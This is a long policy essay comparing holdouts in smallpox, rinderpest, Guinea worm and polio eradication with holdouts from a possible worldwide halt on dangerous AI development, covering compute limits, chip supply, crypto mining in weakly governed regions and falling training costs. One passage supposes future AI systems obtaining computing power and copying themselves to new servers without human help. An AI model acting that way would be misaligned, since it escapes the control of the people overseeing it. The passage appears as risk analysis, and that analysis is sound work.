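A country that expects the other nine to finish will want to finish too, and one that expects any of them to fail will want to stay out. All ten finishing and all ten staying out are therefore both Nash equilibria, because no country can do better by changing its choice alone. The countries mainly need confidence in one another. If each of the other nine is 95% likely to finish, the chance that all nine will is 63%, and joining is worth about $0.3 million on average. If each is only 90% likely, the chance falls to 39%, and joining loses $2.1 million on average.

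Suppose the tenth country is poorer and at war. Elimination would cost it $12 million but be worth only $4 million to it, because the disease is mild and the country has worse problems. It would therefore lose $8 million by eliminating the disease, even if every other country had already done so. The other nine stand to gain $90 million between them, so they should pay the missing $8 million. Any one of them would come out $2 million ahead even if it paid the whole sum.

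The last country's bargaining position improves as the others finish. Before anyone starts, the other nine countries still face $54 million in costs of their own, so they would pay the tenth at most $36 million. Once they have spent the $54 million, they would rationally pay up to $90 million. Somalia's demand for $2 million in November 1976 came at this later stage, whatever the minister's reasons for it.

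Barrett, in *Eradication versus control* (2004), applied this reasoning to smallpox. The United States saved about $150 million a year by ending vaccination. Discounted at 3% a year, those savings were worth about $5 billion, while international donors spent about $100 million on the entire campaign. The American saving would have covered the $16.3 million cost of the Ethiopian programme in 40 days.

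Smallpox eradication was an exceptionally good investment for the world as a whole, though estimates of the return differ. Barrett puts the benefits at about 450 times the international spending, while the 2003 paper gives a ratio of 90 to 1. A 5% discount rate and a total cost of $300 million, including what poor countries spent themselves, would produce the lower figure.

Donors were nevertheless slow to pay. WHO's members approved the first budget, about $50,000 for each country that needed a programme, by two votes. For the next seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) concludes that theory would not have predicted this shortage and that the campaign very nearly failed. The 2004 paper suggests two reasons. The United States may have hoped that others would share the bill, and no group of American voters gained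 enough from eradication to lobby for it.

### Refusal, concealment, war and the absence of a government

In the example, the last country knows how much disease it has, admits it, and can send vaccinators wherever they are needed. Money achieves much less where any of these conditions is missing.

A government that refuses is the simplest holdout to deal with, because someone inside it can reverse the decision, as the Emperor did in Ethiopia. Even a WHO-funded smallpox programme did not appeal to the Ethiopian minister's advisers, because they were protecting their malaria programme. Barrett's model leaves out such internal interests, because it treats each country as a single decision-maker that weighs national costs and benefits.

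Concealment is harder to counter because a government that hides an epidemic appears to be cooperating. The campaign overcame it in Somalia with a case in Kenya that the official records could not explain, private talks, and later an emergency appeal that rewarded full reporting.

Barrett notes that WHO cannot punish a member state and has had to rely on moral persuasion. By 2004 its polio staff were publicly naming governments that fell behind. Publicity can work where everyone already knows about the cases, but it is risky where the government controls that information. In Somalia, fear of being named as the last infected country was probably one reason officials hid their patients.

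In territory contested in war, at least two authorities can stop the work, but none can guarantee anyone's safety. WHO kept some searching going in the Ogaden by working from both sides of the front and hiring people who already lived there. Paying the Ethiopian government could not have secured access to land that the Somali army held. The guerrillas had to believe that the searchers were not helping their enemy, which was harder when the programme's aircraft carried Ethiopian army officers.

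In territory with no functioning government, nobody can permit a campaign across the whole area or order health workers into it. Somalia was in this position after January 1991, when President Siad Barre's government collapsed and clan militias divided the country.

Smallpox offers little direct evidence about that kind of holdout, because Somalia had an effective government in 1977. The government was able to hide hundreds of hospital patients and to organise the work that ended the epidemic. It still controlled the whole country during the two years of searching before certification, according to *The Completion of Global Certification*.

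### How much depended on timing

Ethiopia's last known patient fell ill in August 1976, eleven months before the Somali army invaded. The serious search of the Ogaden had begun only that spring, after success in Bangladesh freed people and money. If the setback in Bangladesh had taken another year to reverse, the search would have begun in the spring of 1977, only months before the invasion.

Eritrea had similar luck, because its last endemic case came before the war there grew much worse. Fenner and colleagues acknowledged, in a passage Barrett quotes, that "fortuitous and unpredictable political developments" had often decided the outcome in the campaign's favour.

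War would not necessarily have defeated the campaign. Somalia ended its own epidemic three months after its army invaded the Ogaden, and searchers kept working in the occupied territory. But those searchers were checking rumours, and to contain an outbreak they would have needed vaccine and people who could stay with a moving band for weeks. The invasion could easily have added a year or more to the campaign, and during that time herders might have carried smallpox into Kenya or back to the Ethiopian highlands.

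Ethiopia declined WHO's help from 1967 to 1969, when the Ogaden was quieter and the Emperor's government was still intact. Because of that delay, the campaign had to finish its work during a revolution and a guerrilla war. A refusal that looks temporary can therefore leave a campaign with a much harder holdout later.

It is unclear whether a campaign should therefore start in the most difficult places. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication*, a systematic review, looked for studies that compared different orders of work, such as starting where transmission was most intense, and found none. For smallpox, WHO's decision to fight the severe form in Asia first probably saved many lives, but it also meant that the campaign reached the Ogaden barely in time.

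### Rinderpest after the Somali state collapsed

Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle and buffalo, is the best test of whether a campaign can eradicate a disease without a government. Severe strains killed most of a herd that had no immunity. An African campaign that began in 1962 nearly ended the disease, but vaccination lapsed in the 1970s and rinderpest spread again from the areas where it had survived. The vaccine had to stay cold, so it seldom reached herders far from a road, and the campaign depended on government veterinary services, which were weakest in those same areas.

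Around 1990 Jeffrey Mariner, an American veterinarian, and his colleagues developed a better way to freeze-dry the vaccine. It now lasted about a month without refrigeration, so vaccinators could carry it on foot through the bush. Aid organisations then trained herders, usually chosen by their own communities, to inject the cattle. In the Afar region of north-eastern Ethiopia, about 20 trained herders vaccinated some 70,000 cattle in 1994, and blood tests indicated that more than four-fifths of the animals were protected. Herders in southern Sudan used the same method during a civil war, and the last confirmed outbreak there was in 1998.

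Rinderpest lasted longest in the Somali pastoral area of southern Somalia, north-eastern Kenya and south-eastern Ethiopia. Smallpox had persisted in much the same territory, for similar reasons. The local strain of rinderpest caused a mild disease that killed few cattle and looked like other diseases. Veterinarians noticed it mainly when it killed buffalo and antelope in Kenya's national parks in the 1990s.

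Aid organisations also trained herders and vaccinated cattle in Somalia, but incomplete vaccination could suppress a mild disease without ending it. Vaccination also left antibodies that made blood tests harder to interpret. Later work therefore relied more on searching for the disease. Veterinarians asked herders about the illnesses they had seen, using the herders' own names for them, and tested the blood of unvaccinated young cattle.

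The last confirmed case of rinderpest was in a wild buffalo in Kenya in 2001, a decade after the Somali government fell. The Food and Agriculture Organization, the United Nations agency that led the campaign, announced eradication on 28 June 2011. *The niche reduction approach*, an article on disease control in poor countries, notes that this was ten years after the last recorded case.

In Somalia, clan elders and herd owners granted access. In return, they got protection for the animals their families lived on, and often treatment for other livestock diseases. The trained herders could earn some income. This was a much better offer than smallpox staff had made to nomads, who had little fear of the mild form of smallpox.

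*Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations*, in The New Republic, uses the rinderpest campaign as evidence that eradication probably needs global institutions, because the last infected country considers only its own benefit. International bodies set the 2010 deadline, coordinated the work and raised money. But Somalia had no national decision-maker for them to persuade or pay, and they depended on people who wanted the vaccine for their own reasons. How much vaccination contributed there is uncertain, since a mild strain might eventually have died out in some herds anyway. Even so, the campaign found and ended the disease, and proved it was gone, although Somalia, the country at the centre of the problem, had no functioning government.

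### The Guinea worm ceasefire in Sudan

People catch Guinea worm, a parasite, by drinking pond water that contains tiny infected crustaceans. About a year later a worm up to a metre long emerges through the skin, usually on the leg. If the patient wades into a pond to ease the pain, the worm releases larvae and the cycle starts again. There is no vaccine or curative drug. Villagers can stop the disease by straining their drinking water through cloth and keeping patients out of ponds.

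By the mid-1990s most of the world's remaining Guinea worm cases were in southern Sudan, where rebels were fighting the government in Khartoum. In March 1995 former American president Jimmy Carter, whose foundation led the campaign against the disease, persuaded the government and the main rebel groups to accept a two-month ceasefire, which they later extended to nearly six months. Health workers handed out more than 200,000 cloth filters, vaccinated children against measles and polio, and treated people for river blindness, another parasitic disease.

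Each side gave access to the territory it held. Both could present themselves as humane to foreign governments and gained time to rest their troops. The other health services gave local commanders something to offer the people under their control. It probably also helped that Carter dealt with both the rebels and the government, and that neither had to recognise the other's claim to the land.

The ceasefire did not come close to ending Guinea worm. Sudan reported about 118,600 cases in 1996, almost twice as many as in 1995. Better reporting may explain much of the increase, but the ceasefire was also short compared with the parasite's life cycle. Six months covers only half a generation of Guinea worm, but about 13 generations of smallpox, which is long enough to end many chains of infection. Filters also wear out, and somebody must return to replace them and look for new patients.

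Sustained progress against Guinea worm came after a peace agreement in January 2005. Southern Sudan, which became independent as South Sudan in 2011, reported more than 20,000 cases in 2006 and only 6 in 2016. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* (Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues, 2017) puts the world total for 2016 at 25 and notes that the cost per case is highest at the end of a programme. The ceasefire let health workers into villages they had been unable to reach, but it took years of peace to finish most of the work.

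### Polio in Somalia

Eradicating polio requires wider access than eradicating smallpox did, because only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis. By the time a doctor sees a paralysed child, the virus may have infected hundreds of others who show no sign of it. Health workers therefore have to vaccinate nearly every young child in a large area several times, not just a ring of people around each patient.

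Wild poliovirus reached Somalia from abroad in 2005 and paralysed about 230 people by 2007. There was no effective national government, so vaccinators negotiated with clan elders and local militias. As with rinderpest, local agreements could replace national permission. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) credits local workers, including Maalin, the last smallpox patient, with helping to end the outbreak.

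Such agreements became much harder to get after the Islamist movement al-Shabaab took over most of southern Somalia. It banned house-to-house vaccination, and elders could not overrule it. When wild polio returned in 2013 and paralysed nearly 200 people, teams vaccinated travellers at bus stations and on the roads out of the closed areas, much as the smallpox programme had set up a belt along the edge of the Ogaden. The outbreak ended in 2014, although teams had been unable to reach hundreds of thousands of children.

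Somalia has not ended vaccine-derived polio, however. Where few children are immune, the weakened live virus in the oral vaccine can spread from child to child and regain the ability to paralyse. One type of vaccine-derived virus has circulated in Somalia since 2017. WHO (2025) recorded a case in the southern port of Kismayo in November 2025, and WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) listed new detections in August 2026 in three regions, including the one around Mogadishu. GPEI's *27th meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification of Eradication* (2026) names Somalia among the mostly war-torn places where most of the world's 14 million unvaccinated children live.

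Vaccine-derived polio also creates a holdout problem that smallpox never had. *Economic considerations for the eradication endgame* (2013) explains that countries will have to stop using the live oral vaccine after wild polio is gone. Any country that continued would expose the others to vaccine-derived virus, so the campaign will again need every country to cooperate.

Al-Shabaab collects taxes and runs courts in the areas it controls, and it can enforce a ban on vaccinators. These areas are closer to a country whose government refuses a campaign than to ungoverned territory, but most states treat al-Shabaab as a terrorist organisation, which limits what a United Nations agency can openly offer it. Somalia had better results where authority was divided among many local leaders than where one hostile movement held it.

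### Polio in Afghanistan and Pakistan

Afghanistan and Pakistan are the only countries where wild poliovirus is still endemic. While the Taliban were fighting the Afghan government, vaccinators often worked on both sides of the front. From 2007 some carried a letter of support from the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, much as smallpox teams in Ethiopia had carried one from the Emperor. In 2018 the Taliban stopped house-to-house visits in the areas they held, suspecting that vaccinators were collecting information for air strikes and night raids.

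Pakistani militants had better evidence for a similar suspicion. In 2011 the CIA used a sham hepatitis vaccination drive to look for Osama bin Laden's family. The next year a commander in North Waziristan, a district on the Afghan border, banned polio vaccination until American drone strikes stopped. Gunmen also began killing vaccinators and their police guards. Pakistan had 306 polio cases in 2014. A military offensive that year drove hundreds of thousands of people out of the district, and teams vaccinated their children at checkpoints and in the towns where they took refuge. By 2017 the country's annual total had fallen to 8 cases.

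Military force gave vaccinators access to North Waziristan, but it caused great hardship for the people living there, and the gain did not last. Southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the part of Pakistan's north-western province that includes this district, is again one of the main sources of polio infection. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* reported that more than 250,000 children there were out of reach, mainly because of insecurity.

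The Taliban have governed Afghanistan since 2021, so polio vaccinators there no longer work across a front line. The Taliban allowed national campaigns after taking power and still cooperate, but since October 2024 they have not allowed house-to-house vaccination, the method that works best. The WHO committee attributes the halt to security concerns. Parents now bring children to a mosque or another central site. KabulNow (2026) cites WHO's view that this has lowered coverage in remote and conflict-affected areas. Central sites miss the youngest children in particular, since a mother may not be able to travel with a baby.

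The latest counts from the two countries have moved in opposite directions:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 21 | 42 by 23 October |
| Pakistan | 30 | 12 by 4 December |

The Afghan figures come from Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). WHO's bulletin at the end of December 2025 listed only nine Afghan cases for that year, so laboratories presumably confirmed the others later. Pakistan's 2025 total comes from the same bulletin, which also lists 608 Pakistani sewage samples that contained the virus that year. Counting paralysed children therefore misses most of the spread.

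Afghan officials blame the increase on refugees returning from Pakistan, where the virus is also endemic. Somali officials blamed Ethiopia in 1976, with some justification. Returning families may well have brought polio into Afghanistan, but Pakistan's cases fell in the year that Afghanistan's doubled. An expert group that met in May also found that transmission was intense in southern Afghanistan and that the virus was spreading from there to other areas. GPEI's *Technical Advisory Group sets priorities and benchmarks to end polio* (2026) reports that the group concluded current methods in the south were not good enough for eradication.

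The group identified two other main reservoirs, southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa and the Pakistani city of Karachi. It saw progress elsewhere, including in eastern Afghanistan, and found the virus in a smaller area than in 2025. Some of this progress has since been lost. In November, Madina Hassan (2026) reported in Persian for the Afghan news agency Khaama Press that WHO had warned that detections in the east had been rising for six months.

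Pakistan's latest polio patient is a five-year-old in Bannu, a district of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa that has had four of this year's cases. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026) quotes officials as saying that insecurity had kept vaccinators from some children there. High national coverage cannot make up for a gap of this kind. The national campaign planned for 12–18 December aims to reach more than 45 million children. The 250,000 whom the WHO committee described as out of reach would be just over 0.5 per cent of that number, yet Khyber Pakhtunkhwa has had 10 of the country's 12 cases.

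WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives 2026 as the target for ending endemic transmission of wild polio. With Pakistan still reporting new cases in December, the campaign will almost certainly miss it.

### Whose priority is eradication?

Critics of eradication argue that it benefits outsiders more than the people in the last infected places. The smallpox campaign is good evidence for this. The United States gained a great deal although it had no smallpox, while Ethiopian officials faced malaria and then famine. Between 1977 and 1979 WHO spent about $2 per inhabitant of Somalia to end an epidemic with 13 recorded deaths and prove it was over. Measles, malaria and diarrhoea killed far more Somali children, and a health minister free to decide how to spend the money would have been unlikely to choose smallpox.

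One reply is that donors would not have given the minister the money for anything else. Barrett argues that rich countries that have eliminated measles at home gain nothing directly by paying to control it in poor ones, so such payments are aid. Eradication would save them money by letting them stop vaccinating, so they may fund work they would not otherwise support. Poor countries can also gain a great deal from eradication. By Barrett's figures, India benefited from smallpox eradication about as much as the United States did, mostly through avoided infections, and its extra costs were only about $17 million.

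But foreign money does not cover everything, because a campaign also takes up the time of local health workers, who are scarce in the last places with the disease, and some of them die doing the work. Outsiders paid more than nine-tenths of the cost of the smallpox campaign in Ethiopia, whereas Barrett reports that even the poorest countries were paying between a quarter and a half of the local costs of polio vaccination. The objection is therefore stronger against the polio campaign. It is also a good reason for outsiders to pay the whole cost in the last places, as they should in the worked example.

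Campaigns have also tried to offer people something they want more than the vaccine. In GPEI's *Polio News* (2026), UNICEF's executive director, Catherine Russell, argues that polio vaccination can bring other health services to children who would otherwise miss them. Children in Afghanistan's November campaign were due to receive deworming tablets, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan launches anti-polio campaign to vaccinate 12.8 mln children* (2026). Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026) says children will get vitamin A in December, when Pakistan and Afghanistan vaccinate at the same time.

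A tablet and a dose of vitamins are useful, but they don't replace a clinic that can treat a sick child. Rinderpest vaccinators had an easier task because herders already wanted the vaccine. Polio vaccinators return to the same families many times to protect children against a disease that most parents have never seen, and parents may reasonably ask why nobody comes about the water or the fevers. Still, if the campaign stopped, children in these places would suffer first. The wild virus has paralysed at least 54 people in Afghanistan and Pakistan this year.

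## Whether dangerous AI development could settle in weakly governed places

Smallpox, rinderpest and polio all held out longest where governments had little reach. Some researchers now want a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development. Like eradication, a halt would have to work everywhere, because one developer who carried on could endanger everyone. But smallpox needed only people to infect, while an AI developer needs chips, electricity, engineers and money, which are scarce in places like the Ogaden.

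### What the proposals would restrict

Developers train an AI model by having specialised chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text or performs tasks well. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes, called training compute, is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits based on training compute. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research into better training methods and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

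Sixteen H100s, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (a plausible rate for a large training run), would reach the lower limit in 18 days and the upper limit in almost five years. The limits are deliberately low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, each took at least four times the upper limit to train.

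Other definitions depend on what a system can do. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or do either after modification. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, is also concerned with AI that helps to build AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, without human oversight.

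*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers track pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would stop at common limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A limit on loss would still apply if somebody found a way to train the same model with fewer chips. But outsiders can't measure the loss of a model they don't know about, though they may notice a large building full of chips.

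### What a leading training run needs in 2026

The largest training run of publicly known size, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. At the rate assumed above, about 145,000 H100s would need 100 days to do this. Later runs have probably been larger, because the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

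Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* uses Epoch's data to estimate that the largest training run draws over 100 megawatts (MW), as much as a small city. A companion chart, *The price of the frontier*, puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure includes only the run's share of the hardware cost, so a developer who had to build a site from nothing would pay much more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in northern China that has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and 170 MW of power for its computers, and cost about $6.4 billion. The site would need about six months to repeat the Grok 4 training run.

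The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s and draws 1,246 MW, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with San Diego's average of about 800 MW. Cooling and other equipment typically add 20–50% to a site's power needs. A site this size does many jobs at once, so one training run does not need all of it. In principle, the whole site could repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten days.

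Skilled people are also scarce. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI research. The Somali smallpox programme, by contrast, recruited most of its 3,301 field staff locally within a few months.

A few countries and companies hold most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

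About 18% of the computing power is therefore somewhere else. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so these other places may have around 3 million, enough for about 20 training runs the size of Grok 4's at once. Most of these chips are presumably in stable countries that can power and protect them. But the absolute number matters more than the share, because a single run could produce a dangerous model.

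Weakly governed places are poor hosts for frontier AI training today. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, points out in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that people can use AI chips remotely. A team in a lawless port could rent computers in Virginia, but the American authorities could order the owner to cut the team off. To escape every government, the team would need to put the chips themselves out of reach. For now that would mean importing tens of thousands of them, supplying them with steady power and trusting whoever controlled the land not to seize them.

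### What happened with cryptocurrency mining

Large-scale computing has nevertheless settled in several weakly governed places. Cryptocurrency miners run computers that compete to solve puzzles for new units of a digital currency such as Bitcoin. Electricity is their main running cost, so they go where it is cheap or where nobody collects the bills.

In Abkhazia, a territory that broke away from Georgia and depends on Russia, most residents do not pay for electricity, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting. The government banned cryptocurrency mining in December 2018, according to Khashig's *Abkhazia without electricity and business above all*, and later legalised it. Officials then tried to ban it again, but the ban did not work. JAMnews reports that illegal mining raised the territory's electricity consumption by half. During one crisis, made worse by low water at the main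 hydroelectric plant, people had less than five hours of electricity during the day, and power at night depended on small purchases from Russia.

On 18 December 2024, while Abkhaz legislators were debating another ban on crypto mining, one member of parliament shot another dead. Witnesses cited in JAMnews' *Abkhazia's "crypto curse"* said the two sides had been arguing over whether to exempt miners who used small hydroelectric plants, but *Abkhazia sees the Kremlin's dark side* calls the motive unclear. Cryptonewz's *Abkhazia Says It Has Shut Down 'All Large Crypto Mining Farms'* reports that the energy minister later said the large farms had closed and the remaining miners used 40–45 MW. The minister had reason to make the crackdown sound successful, but even at that rate, miners would use as much electricity in about ten months as the 327 million kilowatt-hours that Russia gave Abkhazia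 as aid.

Four mainly Serb municipalities in northern Kosovo did not pay for electricity for years because they rejected the authority of the government in Pristina. RFE/RL put their unpaid bill at about €12 million a year. At an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that equals an average load of about 20 MW for homes and cryptocurrency miners combined. The government banned cryptocurrency mining throughout Kosovo on 31 December 2021, during an energy emergency, according to Fortune (2022). Police had seized nearly 430 machines by 12 January, and bne IntelliNews reports that two later raids in the north took nearly 200 more.

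The raids did not end mining there. A resident told reporters for Prishtina Insight that people were mining in "every second or third house", and the reporters found that the authorities seemed to tolerate it. They put the cost to the state at €40 million over three years. That is slightly more than the whole region's unpaid electricity bills for three years, so it probably includes ordinary household use. Tizard's *End Of Free Electricity For Cryptocurrency Miners In Northern Kosovo* reports that customers have started to receive bills, which may matter more than the raids.

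Libya had the largest Bitcoin mining industry of the three. Rival governments and militias have divided the country for much of the time since 2011. Its miners produced about 0.6% of the world's Bitcoin in 2021, the most of any Arab or African country, according to CSIS's *Blame It on the Bitcoin*. A report on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, puts their electricity use at about 0.855 terawatt-hours a year, or 98 MW on average. That was about 2% of Libya's electricity.

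The Libyan central bank banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2018. The New Arab's *Libya cracks down on illegal bitcoin mining amid rapid sector growth* reports that security forces arrested 50 Chinese nationals and seized an estimated 100,000 machines in a 2023 raid. Mining machines usually draw more than a kilowatt each, so 100,000 of them would have used more power than all of Libya's miners did in 2021. Either mining had grown quickly or the estimate was too high. In November 2025 nine people received three-year sentences for mining inside a steel factory. But Libyan Express' *Libya's crypto boom goes underground* reports that militias protect other mines in return for a share of the profits, and that local officials can't or won't stop them.

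### How training an AI model differs from mining

Electricity would not rule Libya out, since its miners used almost as much as the largest known training run. But mining machines work independently, so thousands of small owners can keep them in garages and factories, and a blackout or a raid stops only some of them. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so they normally have to be in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections. Developers save copies of the model as they go, so a power cut would not destroy the work, but frequent blackouts would leave very expensive chips idle.

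AI chips also cost far more than mining computers. Kosovo police once stopped a car carrying 15 mining computers worth about €3,000 each, while an H100 costs about $31,000, based on the price Scher and colleagues give for 16 of them. Cheap electricity offsets little of that cost. In 2019 Transnistria, a Russian-backed territory that broke away from Moldova, offered miners power at 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, according to RUSI's *The Other Bitcoin Boom*. The American price in 2024 was 12.7 cents. For a site like Horinger, with 170 MW of computers running all year, the difference would save $125 million a year, or about 2% of what the site cost to build. An extra one-in-fifty chance each year of losing the site to a militia would cancel that saving.

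This calculation explains why companies don't build frontier data centres in such places now, when they can build them legally in Texas. Under a worldwide ban, a developer would move to escape enforcement and might accept much higher costs and risks. Transnistria also passed a law in 2018 to encourage cryptocurrency mining. A local authority with a powerful patron could welcome an AI developer in the same way, although it would then resemble a government that refuses a campaign more than a territory with no government.

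Smugglers have already evaded controls on chip exports. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, more than four times the number in the Grok 4 example. This shows that a determined buyer can get chips in very large numbers. But China has a strong government, plenty of engineers and a large electricity grid, so the smuggling is weak evidence that anyone could use the chips in a place without those advantages.

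### Why the barrier may fall

The physical needs of training protect against hidden development only while they stay large. Better methods and better data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Researchers disagree widely about how fast this happens:

- A 2024 estimate, from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, has the requirement halving every 8.4 months, or falling almost threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses it, alongside other measures.
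- In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the institute where Scher and Barnett work, gives the highest of these estimates.

Small differences in the yearly rate compound into very large ones after a few years. The table starts from a training run the size of Grok 4's (145,000 H100s for 100 days) and assumes that each rate stays constant.

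| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over five years | H100s needed after five years | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32-fold | 4,500 | 13 |
| 3-fold | 243-fold | 600 | 8 |
| 10-fold | 100,000-fold | 1 or 2 | 4 |

If training requirements fell threefold a year, then after five years a developer could train a model as capable as Grok 4 with about $19 million worth of chips and roughly 1 MW of power, about a hundredth of what Libya's miners used. At Ho's tenfold rate, the hardware would fit in an ordinary room. If a future model that took a billion-dollar site to train turned out to be dangerous, its requirements could shrink in the same way. Grok 4 itself is not the concern, since people already use more capable models.

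The tenfold row may exaggerate how quickly small developers would benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones. In an example Ho gives from the paper, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed about 6-fold compared with an older design in a tiny run, but 26-fold in a run 30 times larger. A developer with few chips would gain less from such a discovery than a large company would. However, the paper extends its results to runs at least 100,000 times larger than its experiments, so the pattern may not hold.

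Much of the gain also seems to come from better data, including the output of stronger models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so hidden developers would probably progress more slowly if the leading companies stopped. That is one argument for restricting research as well as training.

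Recent progress has been unusually fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs may account for part of the speedup, so the figure can't be used directly as a rate in the table, but it does make planning around the slowest estimates risky.

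Developers may also learn to split a large training run among many small sites, which would remove one of the main differences from mining. Barnett notes that large AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on this. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but there are far more of them to find.

### Once somebody releases the weights

Training a model is harder than running or copying it. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, and its weights are an ordinary computer file. Barnett puts the weights of the best freely available models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. At 100 megabits a second, a copy would download in less than a day.

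If a developer published the weights of a dangerous model, people could run it in an office in any country, not only a lawless one, on a few chips that no inspector would have reason to notice. Closing the original data centre would not remove the copies, so Barnett classes such a release as almost impossible to reverse. Deleting an unreleased model is not a complete remedy either, because training leaves copies on many machines and no government can prove to its rivals that it has destroyed them all.

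Released weights could also weaken the limits on training. If a model could do AI research, people might use copies of it to find more efficient methods, and the next dangerous model would need fewer chips. Barnett also considers future systems that could obtain computing power and copy themselves to new servers without human help. Their spread would resemble that of a virus more than anything a developer does now, though it wouldn't require people to meet.

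### How a developer differs from a virus

Variola could spread in any camp with unvaccinated people, without outside supplies. An AI developer depends on chips from a very short supply chain, so governments could restrict the supply before the chips reached a weakly governed place. This gives a campaign against dangerous AI development an early advantage that the smallpox campaign lacked, though the advantage shrinks as the number of chips required falls.

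Unlike the smallpox virus, an AI developer could compare countries, move to the one with the weakest enforcement, and leave if that country changed its laws. A country with weak enforcement could therefore matter even if nobody was developing dangerous AI there when the ban began. People also evaded the smallpox campaign by hiding patients, but many cooperated once patients could stay near home and the programme paid for their time. A developer determined to finish a model would have less reason to accept such an offer.

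Developers also expect to profit. In Somalia, a reward of about $32 was worth far more than anything a neighbour gained by keeping quiet about a sick child. Somebody who has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run expects to earn more than that from the model. A reward might still persuade an engineer to report the training run, but it would not persuade the owner to stop, and the owner could afford to pay local officials or a militia for protection.

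Closing data centres also builds up nothing comparable to immunity. Every contained outbreak left variola with fewer people to infect. When police close a data centre, the engineers keep their knowledge, and any chips that escape seizure can be moved elsewhere. If methods have improved in the meantime, the next attempt will be cheaper. A ban on dangerous AI development would therefore have to continue for as long as somebody might start again, whereas WHO could stop searching once the last chain of infection had ended.

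Scher and colleagues foresee lifting the restrictions once researchers have a long record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They think this could take decades. Even then, a safe method for building advanced AI would protect people only if every developer capable of building it used that method.

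## How an agreement to stop dangerous AI development could deal with holdouts

As of early December 2026, no international agreement stopped anyone from developing dangerous AI. The smallpox campaign dealt mostly with poor countries that needed outside money, but the most likely holdouts from such an agreement are powerful states and rich companies.

### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

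On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He was speaking at a summit in Barbados, which Xinhua covered in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His proposal would not require anyone to stop dangerous AI development. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

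Two weeks earlier, France had gathered signatures for the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. The developers promised to build ways of shutting down the models they control, but the declaration does not specify when to shut them down. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American Treasury Secretary joined the discussions.

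The two governments may simply prefer to deal with each other, so their absence does not prove that they would reject a binding treaty. In September they agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* adds that they plan to share methods for testing models.

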